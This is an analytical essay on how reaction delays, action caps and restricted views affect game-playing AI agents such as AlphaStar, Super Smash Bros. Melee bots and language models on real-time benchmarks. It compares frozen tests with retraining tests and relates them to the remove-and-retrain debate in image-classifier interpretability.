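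The published results don't show how much the 110 ms delay weakens AlphaStar. All of its ratings against people (6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg) come from games with the delay. Its ratings during training come from games without the delay, but against other agents and on a different scale, so the two sets can't be compared. Vinyals and colleagues describe tests of the action cap and the camera view, but none that compares play with and without the delay.

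There are reasons to expect that an added delay of 110 ms would lower AlphaStar's win rate only slightly. AlphaStar already waited 370 ms on average between observations, so its training had prepared it to act without seeing every moment of a fight. It also learned from people, whose plans have to work at human reaction times. But a Stalker that blinks 110 ms too late may already be dead, and the battles of Fu and colleagues show how badly a policy can perform under a delay it wasn't trained with, although their shortest delay was more than six times as long. A simple, direct test would have been to play the final agent against a fixed set of league opponents with and without the added delay.

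### Pausing the game for language models

Unlike AlphaStar, language models can be too slow for real-time play, taking seconds or minutes to choose an action. To test the quality of their decisions, researchers give them more time by pausing the game while the model generates its response, then compare the model's score with its score in real time.

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested models on games from the 1990s and added a paused version, VideoGameBench Lite, to separate reasoning from reaction time. The best models completed 0.48% of the full benchmark in real time and 1.6% of the paused version. These figures give no evidence that pausing helped, because the two averages cover different sets of games. The real-time figure comes from a single score of 4.8% on *Kirby's Dream Land*, averaged over ten games. The same score averaged over the paused version's three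 test games would be 1.6%.

Later benchmarks compare the same tasks with and without time pressure. For *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built 100 small visual games whose clocks they could slow or stop. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, passed 9% of them at normal speed, 17% when the games ran four times slower, 48% at 16 times slower, 57% at 64 times slower and 75% when they paused for each action. The tasks were otherwise identical, so most of its failures at normal speed came from being too slow.

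Speed can also reverse the ranking of two models. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of actions in about half a second. With the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six game types. With the games running, it averaged 1.51 on a 100-point progress scale, and Jev averaged 13.51. In one recorded game of Snake, a left turn was safe when the model saw the board, but the response took 824 ms and the snake moved every 667 ms. The snake had moved down a row by the time it turned, and it hit a fatal object.

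The size of such a gap depends partly on the computers that run the model, since faster hardware shortens the delay without improving the model's decisions. *Realtime-Bench* (2026), a separate benchmark with a similar name, avoids this dependence by advancing the game by a fixed amount for each word fragment the model produces. The idea comes from *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which found that agents combining quick reactions with slower planning did better under time pressure than agents that relied on either alone.

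A paused score can also give strategy too much credit. Pausing does more than bring the model up to human speed, because the model can examine a jump or a moving target for any length of time while nothing moves. *Gym-Anything-RT* reports that one of its researchers played 20 of the games live and passed 45% of them. Astra's 75% with pauses does not show that it is the better strategist, because the human played without pauses.

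### Whether the objection applies to language models

The Stalker objection applies to agents that developed their plans around superhuman speed in one game. A general language model usually hasn't done this. Much of what it knows about a game presumably comes from text by people who play at human speed, so it should be less likely to favour plans that only a very fast player could carry out. Strategy mismatch should therefore account for a smaller share of its losses, although none of these benchmarks measures this mismatch.

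Execution mismatch remains. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) points out that the environment stands still while a language model reasons in conventional training. The model is therefore not penalized for long deliberation, just as an agent without an action cap is not penalized for wasted orders. Paused play resembles these training conditions, so live play is in effect a frozen test. Aggarwal and Welleck's results fit this account. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting lifted its pass rate from 58% to 75% when the games paused, but only from 8% to 9% when they ran at normal speed.

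Unlike most game-playing networks, a language model can also change how it plays by following written advice from people or other models, with no change to its parameters. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, try out alternatives in paused games and write instructions, such as releasing the jump button before jumping again. Jev's average live score rose from 13.51 to 24.19 with its parameters frozen. Its earlier score had therefore understated what the same parameters could do. But some of the instructions taught Jev how the games work, so the gain doesn't measure mismatch alone.

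When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra write code, it also got around its slowness with small programs that monitored the screen and acted between its responses. In one game, they clicked moving keys within 200 ms. With code, Astra's real-time pass rate rose from 9% to 31%. The model was as slow as before, but its programs could react faster than the average person, so a live test that allows code no longer measures how well a slow player decides.

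## Training an agent under the limit: what changes and what can go wrong

An agent that trains under a limit can learn control habits and plans that suit the limit. It can account for orders that haven't taken effect yet, stop wasting its few actions, or give up massed Stalkers for an army it can control.

In self-play, both sides normally train under the same limit, so the agent practises against slowed opponents. A quick early attack might win many training games because these opponents can't organise a defence in time, but fail against full-speed test opponents. The plans an agent learns therefore depend partly on whether researchers slow its training opponents too.

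The limit can also make learning harder or easier. Reinforcement learning involves working out which of many actions led to a reward, a problem called credit assignment. A delay makes this harder by putting more time and more unrelated events between an action and its result. Taking fewer actions might make it easier. Firoiu and colleagues suggest that an agent able to do nothing on some frames might learn more effectively, because there would be fewer actions to credit.

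A retrained agent's win rate depends both on how well an agent can play under the limit and on how close training came to that level.

### AlphaStar at seven action caps

Vinyals and colleagues compared versions of AlphaStar under seven action caps. The table gives each cap as a share of AlphaStar's normal cap, which is 22 actions per five seconds, or 264 a minute.

| Cap | Actions per minute | Elo rating |
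|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 26 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 66 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 132 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 264 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 528 | 1,411 |
| None | Unlimited | 1,392 |

The experiment used a simplified version of AlphaStar's training. The agents played on one map, always as Protoss against Protoss, for at most 10 billion steps. At the full system's rate of roughly 50,000 steps a second per agent, this takes a little over two days, compared with 44 days for the final AlphaStar. Each agent played half its training games against its current self and half against past versions, with more games against the versions it found hardest to beat. No opponents were trained specifically to find its weaknesses.

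Each rating comes from 11,000 full games against a pool of test agents. Some of the test agents followed one of 17 hand-picked strategies, such as an early attack with flying units. The other 40 were early, relatively weak agents from the full league. A bot that never acts is rated zero, so an agent with a cap of 0% must be too. StarCraft's built-in "elite" bot is rated 603 on the same scale.

Vinyals and colleagues do not say outright that each agent trained and played its rated games under the same cap. They explain the results at looser caps by what the agents learned, which makes sense only if the caps applied during training. Each agent then probably kept its cap for the rated games. If all of them had played those games at the normal cap, the agents trained with looser caps would have lost some of their orders, and part of their lower ratings would be due to execution mismatch.

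The tightest cap that still allowed any play, 10%, lowered the agent's rating by 395 points. The agent at 10% would win about 27% of its games against the agent at 100% by the formula printed in Vinyals and colleagues' paper, or 16% by the bell-curve approximation beside it. Although it could act only once every 2.3 seconds on average, the agent at 10% still rated 542 points above the elite bot.

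Against this pool, the agent trained with 132 actions a minute scored only four points lower than the one trained with 264, a difference that chance could easily produce over 11,000 games. The extra actions therefore added little for an agent that had learned to do without them. A finished agent might still lose many games if researchers halved its cap, but Vinyals and colleagues report no such test of an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Their only test of action caps without retraining used the version that had learned purely by imitation.

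### Why extra actions lowered the rating

The agent with double the normal cap was 129 points below the agent with the normal cap, and the agent with no cap was 148 points below it. By the printed formula, each would win slightly more than 40% of its games against the normal-cap agent.

More freedom to act cannot by itself make the best possible play worse. An agent without a cap can do everything that a capped agent does, simply by never issuing more than 22 actions in five seconds. If W(c) is the highest win rate that any policy could reach against a fixed opponent pool under cap c, then

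W(100%) ≤ W(200%) ≤ W(no cap)

The measured ratings fall over the same range. Training with the looser caps must therefore have missed better policies that were available.

Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the agents with looser caps may have spent more effort refining their control of units than learning diverse strategies. This would fit how reinforcement learning works. A slightly better way to move wounded Stalkers wins a few more games immediately, whereas a new army, like the air units in the first section's example, loses games at first. A looser cap leaves more of these small improvements to find, and an agent could spend its whole training on them.

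If this explanation is right, fast mechanics during training help cause weak strategy as well as hide it. But Vinyals and colleagues offer it only as a possibility, and they do not report which armies or build orders the agents at each cap preferred.

The training opponents could also explain the drop. An agent without a cap presumably practised against copies that also had no cap, so it may have learned to prepare for attacks that the test agents were too slow to make. Its plans could have been good for a faster game. Rating every agent again, against opponents without a cap, would help separate this explanation from the one about wasted effort.

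A third possibility is that the agents with looser caps needed more training. They trained for about a twentieth as long as the final AlphaStar, and might have gone on to learn better strategies once they had run out of easy improvements in control. Luck may also have contributed, because two training runs with the same cap can produce different agents, and Vinyals and colleagues give only one rating for each cap.

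### When poor training looks like a severe limit

Other experiments in the same simplified setup show how much a rating can depend on the training method. The agent that reached 1,540 had learned from human games in several ways. Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents with less help from human games:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
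| Imitation first, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the imitating version | 1,400 |
| The same, with human build orders as well | 1,540 |

The final AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top league of human players, with a cap of 264 actions a minute. Under the same cap, the agent that learned without human games did far worse than StarCraft's built-in "very easy" bot, which has a rating of 418. That agent's poor result therefore doesn't show that the cap prevents good play.

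The choice of training opponents also made a large difference. An agent that trained against all its past versions equally often reached a rating of only 1,143, almost exactly that of the agent that had lost 90% of its actions. Adding opponents that looked for weaknesses raised the rating by 284 points, from 1,540 to 1,824, which is more than any difference among the agents with caps of 25% or more.

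A low win rate after retraining is weak evidence that the limit makes good play impossible, because the training method may have suited the old conditions better. Researchers can reduce this risk by adjusting the method separately for each limit, repeating the training several times, and continuing until the win rate stops rising. Even then, the result shows only that an agent can play at least this well under the limit.

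### AlphaStar with a camera

The same difficulty affects AlphaStar's tests with a restricted view. After the ten wins against TLO and MaNa, DeepMind trained two new agents against the existing league. One could see every visible part of the map at once, as before, while the other had to move a camera. Both passed 7,000 points on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, with the camera agent slightly behind.

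DeepMind used these results to argue that better decisions, not speed or the wider view, had won the matches. The comparison supports only the part about the view. It did not slow the camera agent's reactions or reduce its rate of action, so it could not show how much either had contributed. The leaderboard ratings also came from games between agents, which may not have tested the weaknesses a person would look for.

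MaNa then beat a prototype of the camera version in an exhibition game. This prototype had trained for only seven days, while the league that produced the agents for the earlier matches had run for 14. The camera and the shorter training may each have weakened it, and MaNa had five losses to learn from. Some viewers blamed the agent's judgement, because it kept marching its whole army back and forth as MaNa repeatedly flew a transport in and out of its sight. One game is not enough evidence to tell which of these mattered most.

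Vinyals and colleagues later made a cleaner comparison, using agents trained only to imitate people. The agent with a full view won 96% of its games against the elite bot, and the agent with a camera won 87%. Neither agent had practised against itself, so differences in training opponents can't explain the gap. The gap may be larger or smaller for agents that are then trained with reinforcement learning.

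### Delay in Super Smash Bros. Melee

Delays appear to make training harder than action caps do. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) first trained an agent without an added delay. It read both characters' positions and movements from the game's memory and chose an action every second frame, which gave it a reaction time of about 33 ms. After two weeks of self-play, it played ten ranked professionals. In the games listed, it knocked them out 65 times and was knocked out 36 times.

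Critics objected mainly to the agent's reaction speed. The researchers replied that its character, Captain Falcon, was poorly suited to exploiting fast reactions because his attacks take about 15 frames to become active. They also trained agents with a delay. For a delay of k frames, the network received the previous k + 1 frames and the actions taken during them, so it could in principle work out what its pending actions would do.

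Agents with a delay of two or four frames became fairly strong, but performance fell sharply at around six to ten frames. A delay of six to ten frames is 100 to 167 ms at the game's 60 frames a second, or twice as long if the count covers only the frames the agent saw. The paper gives no scores for the delayed agents.

Firoiu and colleagues suspected that the delay, besides being a handicap in play, made it harder for training to identify which actions had worked, because it separated actions further from their rewards. Their settings suggest how this could happen. The program judged an action by adding up the actual rewards from ten decisions, or 20 frames. An attack that normally hits after 15 frames falls within this window, but a six-frame delay means it hits after 21 frames, just outside it. Any reward that arrives during the delay also counts towards an action that has not yet taken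 effect. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and the exact threshold depends on how they counted frames.

### Predicting the present

In their 2018 study of delay, Firoiu and colleagues first trained agents on six Atari games with delays of up to five decisions, or 333 ms. Longer delays clearly lowered scores in five games, while results for Ms. Pacman were mixed. In Melee, agents trained for a day against the built-in opponent also learned more slowly and finished with lower scores as the delay grew. All these agents received a list of their pending actions, so a lack of that information doesn't explain the results.

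The researchers' solution was to add a second network that predicts the present. Suppose the agent sees state sₜ and has d actions still waiting to take effect. The predictive model P starts from the observed state and applies the waiting actions one at a time:

ŝ₀ = sₜ

ŝᵢ₊₁ = P(ŝᵢ, aₜ₋d₊ᵢ)

Here aₜ₋d is the oldest waiting action and ŝ marks a predicted state. After d rounds, the model has estimated the state in which the agent's next action will take effect. In the earlier example of the running character, the model would start at position 70, apply 15 orders to run right, and reach 100. The policy would then receive 100 as the position and stop, much as it would without a delay.

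For each round, the model combines two kinds of guess:

P(s, a) = F × (s + D) + (1 − F) × N

D is a small change to the previous state, which suits a character that keeps moving. N is an entirely new state, which suits a sudden change such as a character being stunned. F is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each guess counts, and the model calculates it separately for every part of the state. Training adjusts the model to reduce the difference between its predictions and what then happens in the game.

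The new program also dealt with the credit problem from 2017. It did not credit an action with any reward that arrived before the action took effect. During training, the network that estimates future rewards received the true later state, which the program had already recorded, instead of a prediction.

To test the model, the researchers trained three agents with the same delay of four decisions, or 200 ms. One used no prediction, one predicted two decisions ahead, and one predicted all four. Against the built-in opponent, the agents with prediction did slightly worse, which the researchers attributed to the extra computing time and to an opponent that even a simple agent could exploit. When the three agents trained against each other, the one with full prediction won by a wide margin. Since all three had the same delay, much of the weakness of the agent without prediction must have come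 from how it learned.

The last test was against Professor Pro, then the top player in the UK and 41st in the world:

| Delay | Prediction | Days of training | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | None | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 200 ms | Full | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 233 ms | Full | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The agent in the last row is the agent from the row above, after another week of training at the longer delay. These results agree with the games between agents, but they are weak evidence on their own. If prediction had made no difference, all three wins at 200 ms would still have gone to the agent with prediction about 15% of the time.

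Prediction made a human-length delay workable, but the resulting agent did not beat this professional. The two studies don't show how much the delay weakened play, because the 2017 agent had a different network and played different people. Neither study reports adding the delay to an agent already trained without it.

Computing speed was another limit. With a delay of nine decisions, or 300 ms, the model needed so many rounds of prediction that it could no longer keep up with a live game, so a failure at that delay would not have shown whether good play was possible.

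### Mechanical advantages within the limit

A high win rate after retraining may still depend on mechanical advantages that the limit doesn't remove, because training rewards anything that wins under the limit. An agent allowed few actions can learn to waste none of them. An agent with a constant delay can learn exactly when each order will arrive, whereas a person's reaction time varies.

AlphaStar's games against people contain a mild example. StarCraft II counts all actions per minute, and it separately counts effective actions, which leave out redundant ones such as repeated orders. Vinyals and colleagues report both averages:

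| Side | AlphaStar, all actions | Humans, all actions | AlphaStar, effective actions | Humans, effective actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 183 | 174 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 187 | 165 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 211 | 205 |

AlphaStar acted less often than its human opponents whichever side it played, but it issued more effective actions. With Protoss, about 91% of its actions were effective, compared with 71% for people. Counting only total actions would therefore make AlphaStar seem slower than its opponents.

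The gap in effective actions is small, and people had much higher peaks. Choosing which orders matter is also partly a strategic skill, so the advantage isn't purely mechanical. But people repeat orders partly out of habit and to keep their hands moving, which has little to do with strategy. A cap on all actions penalizes people for that habit, while an agent without it can use its whole allowance on useful orders.

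Retraining can replace one mechanical advantage with another. An agent that used to win by acting ten times a second might learn to win with four perfectly placed orders instead. Its strategy might also have improved, but the win rate alone would not show whether it had.

### How imitation shapes the plans

Learning from human games makes training much easier, as the rise from 149 to 1,540 shows, but it also favours plans and habits that suit human mechanics. DeepMind attributes AlphaStar's modest average action rate against TLO and MaNa partly to its training on human games.

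In the experiment with seven caps, the rating of 1,145 at the 10% cap may understate what is possible with 26 actions a minute. Hardly anyone plays serious StarCraft that slowly, so the human games contain few plans designed for that speed. The best plan might look strange, and the penalty for drifting away from human play would discourage the agent from trying it. The same penalty discourages an agent without a cap from trying plans that only a superhumanly fast player could use. Imitation therefore makes the agents' plans more alike than they would be if each had learned freely.

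However, it does not fully explain why the agents with looser caps did worse. An agent that stayed close to human play should have gained little from extra actions, but it would not necessarily have played worse.

*Project Nabla writeup* (2022) describes a later Melee project in which imitation had less influence on the agents' play as reinforcement learning continued. The agents first imitated recorded games, mostly by tournament players, and then improved through self-play. Their delay was only two frames, so they could react far faster than people. After a little reinforcement learning, they often still played as if they had human reactions. With more, they increasingly exploited their speed and became less humanlike.

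An agent playing the character Falco won less than 30% of its games against the strongest built-in opponent after imitation alone, and more than 80% after reinforcement learning. People who played against the agents complained that they relied too heavily on smash attacks, which are powerful but leave the attacker open if they miss. *Project Nabla writeup* attributes this habit partly to the agents' reaction speed and partly to their failure to punish missed attacks as professionals do. This is a small-scale version of the Stalker problem, in which a choice that is risky for a person becomes attractive to a faster player. The evidence comes from watching the agents play, not from measuring how their choices changed during training.

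Firoiu has since turned to imitation too. In *Slippi-AI (Phillip II)*, written under the name vladfi1, he describes a successor to his earlier agents that starts from recorded human games and plays "a lot more like a human" as a result. An agent like this might lose less in a frozen test than one trained only by self-play, because its plans would already suit slower reactions. That advantage would come from the people it had copied, and the test would not show whether it could have found such plans by itself.

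## What the difference between the two tests measures

Testing a trained agent under a limit, first without further training and then after retraining under the same limit, produces two win rates. The difference between them has a precise meaning only under conditions that are easy to violate.

Let W(p, c) be the win rate of policy p under limit c against a fixed opponent pool. A larger c means a stricter limit, and c = 0 means no limit. Call the policy trained without a limit p0 and the policy trained under the limit pc. Then:

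frozen loss = W(p0, 0) − W(p0, c)

retrained loss = W(p0, 0) − W(pc, c)

adaptation gain = W(pc, c) − W(p0, c)

The adaptation gain is the frozen loss minus the retrained loss. The full-speed win rate W(p0, 0) cancels out, so researchers can calculate the gain from only the games played under the limit.

### Why the gain should not be negative

Suppose pc is the best policy under limit c against this pool. Then for every policy p that training could have produced,

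W(pc, c) ≥ W(p, c)

The old policy p0 is one of these, and pc is the best of them under the limit, so W(pc, c) ≥ W(p0, c) and the adaptation gain is zero or more.

The proof requires the same pool and the same limit on both sides, and p0 must be among the policies that retraining could have reached. The last condition holds if both agents use the same kind of network, even if the retrained agent has extra inputs it could ignore, such as a list of pending orders. It can fail if the retrained agent has a smaller network.

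Training rarely finds the best policy. If pc's win rate is ε below that of the best policy under the limit, the measured gain is ε smaller than the possible gain. If ε is larger than the possible gain, the measured gain is negative.

An experiment with AlphaStar shows how large ε can be. Vinyals and colleagues trained agents against a fixed mixture of ten opponents, and the agent trained with their full method won 82% of its games. During training, this method uses a second network that estimates who is winning, based on both players' information. When that network was given only the agent's own information, the resulting agent won 22%. The second network is not used after training, so the agents differed only in how they were trained, and the weaker one was at least 60 percentage points short of what was possible.

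The bound applies to any change of conditions, including the removal of a limit, and AlphaStar's result without an action cap violates it. An agent that kept to the normal cap in uncapped games would keep its rating, but the agent trained without a cap rated 148 points lower. Measured in ratings instead of win rates, the gain from training for the new condition was therefore −148 points.

Unless chance produced the difference, at least one condition of the proof must have failed. Besides the short training and the separate pool of test agents, the extra training games against the hardest opponents may have contributed. Vinyals and colleagues explain that this weighting is meant to produce an agent that beats every opponent, not one with the highest average win rate. An agent could come closer to beating every opponent and still win less often against the test pool.

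Changing the opponent pool between the two measurements can also reverse the sign of the measured gain. Suppose p0 wins 40% of its games under the limit and pc wins 65% against the same opponents. Against a stronger pool, pc might win only 35%. Subtracting p0's 40% would then give a gain of −5 percentage points, even though retraining had helped.

Chance also matters when the gain is small. With 1,000 games for each agent and win rates near 50%, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a difference of −3 points is compatible with no real difference.

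### Why the gain is tiny for small limits

The two tests should give almost the same loss when the limit is very mild. This follows from the envelope theorem, a standard result about how the best achievable value changes with conditions.

Suppose one number x describes a control habit, such as how far ahead of a moving target the agent aims, and the win rate varies smoothly with both x and c. Without a limit, the agent has already found the best x, so a small change to x in either direction has almost no effect on the win rate.

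A small limit moves the top of the hill slightly. At the agent's old position, the ground now slopes by about kc, where k measures how strongly the limit favours a change of habit. If the agent changes x by d, its win rate changes by about

kcd − ½hd²

where h measures how sharply the hill curves. The best change is d = kc/h. Substituting this into the expression gives the adaptation gain:

k²c² / 2h

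The gain from retraining grows with the square of the limit, so halving a small limit cuts the gain to a quarter. The loss from slower mechanics usually grows in proportion to the limit, so it is larger than the gain when the limit is small enough.

In an invented example, an agent wins 80% of its games without a delay. Each 100 ms of delay lowers its win rate by 3 percentage points that no training can recover. If the agent doesn't aim further ahead, it loses another 2 points at 100 ms, and this second loss grows with the square of the delay.

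| Delay | Retrained agent | Frozen agent | Adaptation gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 78.5% | 78.0% | 0.5 points |
| 100 ms | 77.0% | 75.0% | 2 points |
| 200 ms | 74.0% | 66.0% | 8 points |

At 50 ms, mismatch accounts for a quarter of the frozen agent's loss. At 200 ms it accounts for more than half.

The argument holds only if p0 was the best policy without a limit. If it was not, retraining may add improvements unrelated to the limit, and the gain will not shrink to zero as the limit does. The argument also doesn't establish how small the limit must be for the approximation to be useful. In the Marine battles described earlier, even the shortest delay tested cut the frozen agents' win rate to zero, which is far outside that range. For an action cap, c should count from the point where the cap starts to block orders, since a cap that the agent never reaches has no effect.

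### When the best plan changes

The envelope argument depends on the agent being able to adapt through small adjustments. An agent can aim slightly further ahead, but switching to a different army may require different buildings from the first minutes of the game, and a small change to the old plan can be worse than either the old plan or the new one played properly.

Suppose there are two plans, M and S. Plan M depends on fast mechanics, and plan S much less so:

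| Plan | No limit | Under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| M | 90% | 40% |
| S | 75% | 65% |

Training without a limit produces an agent that plays M and wins 90% of its games. When the limit is applied to this frozen agent, it keeps playing M and its win rate falls 50 points, to 40%. The agent retrained under the limit switches to S and wins 65%, a loss of 25 points. The adaptation gain is the difference between the two losses, which is also 25 points.

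To divide this gain, suppose M would win 50% under the limit if the agent's control suited the limit. Fixing the control then recovers 10 points (40 to 50), which is the loss from execution mismatch. Switching from M to S after that recovers another 15 points (50 to 65), which is the loss from strategy mismatch. As in the earlier Stalker example, the split could differ if the plan changed before the control.

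Now suppose researchers tighten the limit gradually, each plan's win rate falls linearly, and control is never repaired. By the full limit, M has fallen by 50 points and S by 10. The two plans have the same win rate, 71.25%, when the limit is at 37.5% of its full strength. Until then M is the better plan, so the gain is zero. The gain is 5 points at half strength and 25 at full strength.

This pattern does not follow the square law. Researchers who tried only mild limits would find no gain and might conclude that the agent's plans suited slow play. But if the two plans were equally good without a limit, the agent might have settled on M by luck, and the gain would then grow in proportion to the limit from the start.

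Retraining may also fail to find S, just as a policy skilled with ground units may never discover a better air strategy. The agent then still plays M, but controls it well, and wins 50%. The measured gain is 10 points, all from better control, and doesn't include the 15 points due to strategy mismatch.

The relative size of these losses depends on the scale used. In win rate, the retrained loss is half the frozen loss. If all the games were against one opponent, the same results on the chess Elo scale would be losses of about 274 points for the retrained agent and 452 for the frozen one, which makes the retrained loss 61% of the frozen loss. Retraining helped on both scales, but the claim that half of the loss was due to mismatch is true only for win rate.

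### Three meanings of strategic skill

The adaptation gain does not measure strategic skill, because it would be zero both for an agent that already played S well at human speed and for one that retraining never raised above the frozen agent's 40%. People could mean at least three things by "strategic skill", and whether either test measures it depends on which they mean.

Strategic skill can mean how well the agent makes decisions without retraining. The frozen test comes closest to measuring this, and its result in the example is 40%. That figure somewhat understates the quality of the agent's decisions, because 10 points of the loss come from orders that arrive at the wrong time or never arrive.

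Another meaning is how well the agent could do with its current plans if its control were repaired. In the example this is 50%, and neither test produces that number. The frozen result is a lower bound if the repair does no harm, and the retrained result is an upper bound only if retraining found the best policy.

Strategic skill can also mean what the training method can learn under the limit. The retraining test measures this, and its result is 65%. That result describes a different agent from the one that played the original matches, even if both have the same name.

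Much of the argument over AlphaStar mixes two claims. DeepMind claimed that the agents that beat TLO and MaNa won through superior decisions. A new agent trained under stricter limits could not confirm that, however well it played. The other claim is that reinforcement learning can produce strategy good enough to beat professionals at human speed. A strong retrained agent would be good evidence for this. If an already trained agent played much worse under the limits without retraining, that would be poor evidence against it.

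What the difference means also depends on whether the original agent already knew plan S. If it could play S well but chose M, retraining changed only its choice. If it had never learned S, retraining taught it S, and the improvement came from the training method and the extra experience.

Unusually, researchers can tell AlphaStar which strategy to play. Its policy accepts a summary of a strategy from a human game, including the player's first 20 buildings and units. Changing this summary can change what the agent builds without changing its parameters. In its rated games, AlphaStar played without the summary and chose its own strategy. Vinyals and colleagues also report that the version trained only to imitate people could build every unit in the game and varied its play from one game to the next. An agent like this has probably encountered many slower plans, but its ability to build an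 army doesn't show that it can win with one.

If researchers gave the frozen agent a summary of S and it won close to 65% of its games under the limit, that would show it could already play S but had failed to choose it. A critic could reasonably count that failure against its strategic skill. But a person who switches plans after a few defeats remembers those defeats, while AlphaStar's policy receives no information from earlier games. It would have to detect that it had become slow within a single game, possibly after it had already built the wrong army.

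### The same dispute over image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers, which are networks that assign labels to pictures, have argued over a similar choice for years. Some methods estimate which pixels mattered most to a classifier's decision. An obvious way to check such an estimate is to blank out those pixels and see how far the classifier's accuracy falls.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected that the classifier was never trained on pictures with blanked-out pixels. Its accuracy may fall because the pictures are unfamiliar, even if they still contain enough information. To test this, they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with an average colour. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact pictures to 0.5% on the altered ones. New classifiers trained on the altered pictures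 averaged 63.53% over five training runs.

In the terms used here, the frozen loss was 76.18 points, the retrained loss 13.15 and the adaptation gain 63.03. The retrained loss was much smaller because the pictures still contained most of what a classifier needed. Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which trains new classifiers after each removal. Three widely used methods for estimating which pixels matter had seemed to work in the frozen test, but under ROAR, removing the pixels they selected lowered accuracy no more than removing pixels at random.

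A small artificial problem in the same paper shows why the two tests can disagree without either being wrong. Only four of its 16 inputs carried information about the answer, and Hooker and colleagues removed the other 12 first. The frozen model's accuracy still fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until the researchers started removing the useful inputs.

The formula for the data suggests a reason. A random disturbance affected all 16 inputs, so a model could use the 12 "useless" ones, which contained nothing about the answer, to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. The frozen model would then have depended on those 12 inputs, while a retrained model could cancel the disturbance with the four it had left. On this reading, both tests were correct, but the frozen test measured what the original model relied on and the retraining test measured what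 the task required.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained classifier is not the one whose decisions the estimate was meant to explain. They also note that if two inputs carry the same information, removing one may do no damage, because the new classifier can use the other. Similarly, an agent that loses plan M may win with S instead. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) tries to solve the problem of redundant inputs for text by removing words in stages and retraining at each stage.

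Later critics have focused on the change of model. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that the frozen test measures a particular model, while ROAR reveals more about the dataset. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) adds that a network may never have learned to use some of the information in its training data. If a retrained network starts using it, a correct account of the original network looks wrong. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still counts ROAR among the more defensible measures, because it controls for how unusual the altered pictures are.

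Retraining produces a different model, which is a more serious objection for classifiers than for games. An explanation of a classifier's decision is always about the original classifier. But a claim about strategic skill may be about a training method, in which case researchers need to test a new agent.

Retraining can also teach a model to exploit the way the test works. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier trained to detect whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. If the test blanks out the object, a retrained classifier can stay accurate by locating the blank area. A retrained game agent could similarly learn when its action cap resets and save its orders for two bursts, one just before the reset and one just after. It would win more often under the limit without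 having better plans for slow play.

How pixels are removed can matter as much as how many. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each picture in a set of bird photographs and retrained the classifier. Accuracy was 70.99% when they removed randomly chosen scattered pixels and 28.15% when they removed a single randomly chosen rectangle. They also blurred the estimation methods' maps of important pixels. Blurring cannot add information about the classifier, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. In games, two action caps with the same average rate may likewise lead to quite different adaptation gains.

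*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test between the two extremes. It trains the classifier a little further on pictures with random parts missing, then uses the same classifier to compare all the estimation methods. The classifier gets used to missing pixels without learning where any particular method removes them. To check the test, the researchers damaged an estimation method by increasing amounts, so that they knew the correct ranking in advance. The test recovered this ranking better than earlier tests did.

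Cai and colleagues retrain only the classifier's last layer. This is closer to repairing an agent's control, because most of what the original network learned stays in place. Their evidence is weaker than Zheng and colleagues'. On three small datasets, their test favoured the method they expected, on theoretical grounds, to be best. On one large network, the same method performed at about chance level, and they looked for the cause in the method rather than the test.

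Retraining one part of a game agent would be harder to interpret than retraining a classifier's last layer, which turns features the network has already found into a label. AlphaStar has no layer that handles only timing and clicks, so retraining any part of it could change its plans as well as its control.

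## Capture the Flag: a frozen test and a retraining test on one kind of agent

DeepMind has run both a frozen test and a retraining test on agents that play Capture the Flag in Quake III Arena, a first-person shooting game from 1999. Each of two teams has a base with a flag. To score a capture, a player touches the other team's flag, carries it home and runs into their own team's flag, which must be at the base. Players can shoot, or "tag", opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and reappear at their own base after a delay. The team with the most captures after five minutes wins.

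*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the agents as FTW, short for "For the Win". A later version, *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), appeared in *Science*. The researchers trained 30 agents together for about 450,000 games on randomly generated maps, with changing teammates and opponents. Imitating human games pulled AlphaStar towards plans that work at human speed. The FTW agents never learned from human games, and nothing else in their training had that effect, so the objection to frozen tests should apply to them more strongly.

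An FTW agent receives an 84-by-84-pixel picture 15 times a second and each time chooses one of 540 combinations of moving, turning, jumping and tagging. People see a sharper picture 60 times a second and can turn by any amount, while the agent has only two sizes of sideways turn.

### Where the agents were better than people, and where they were worse

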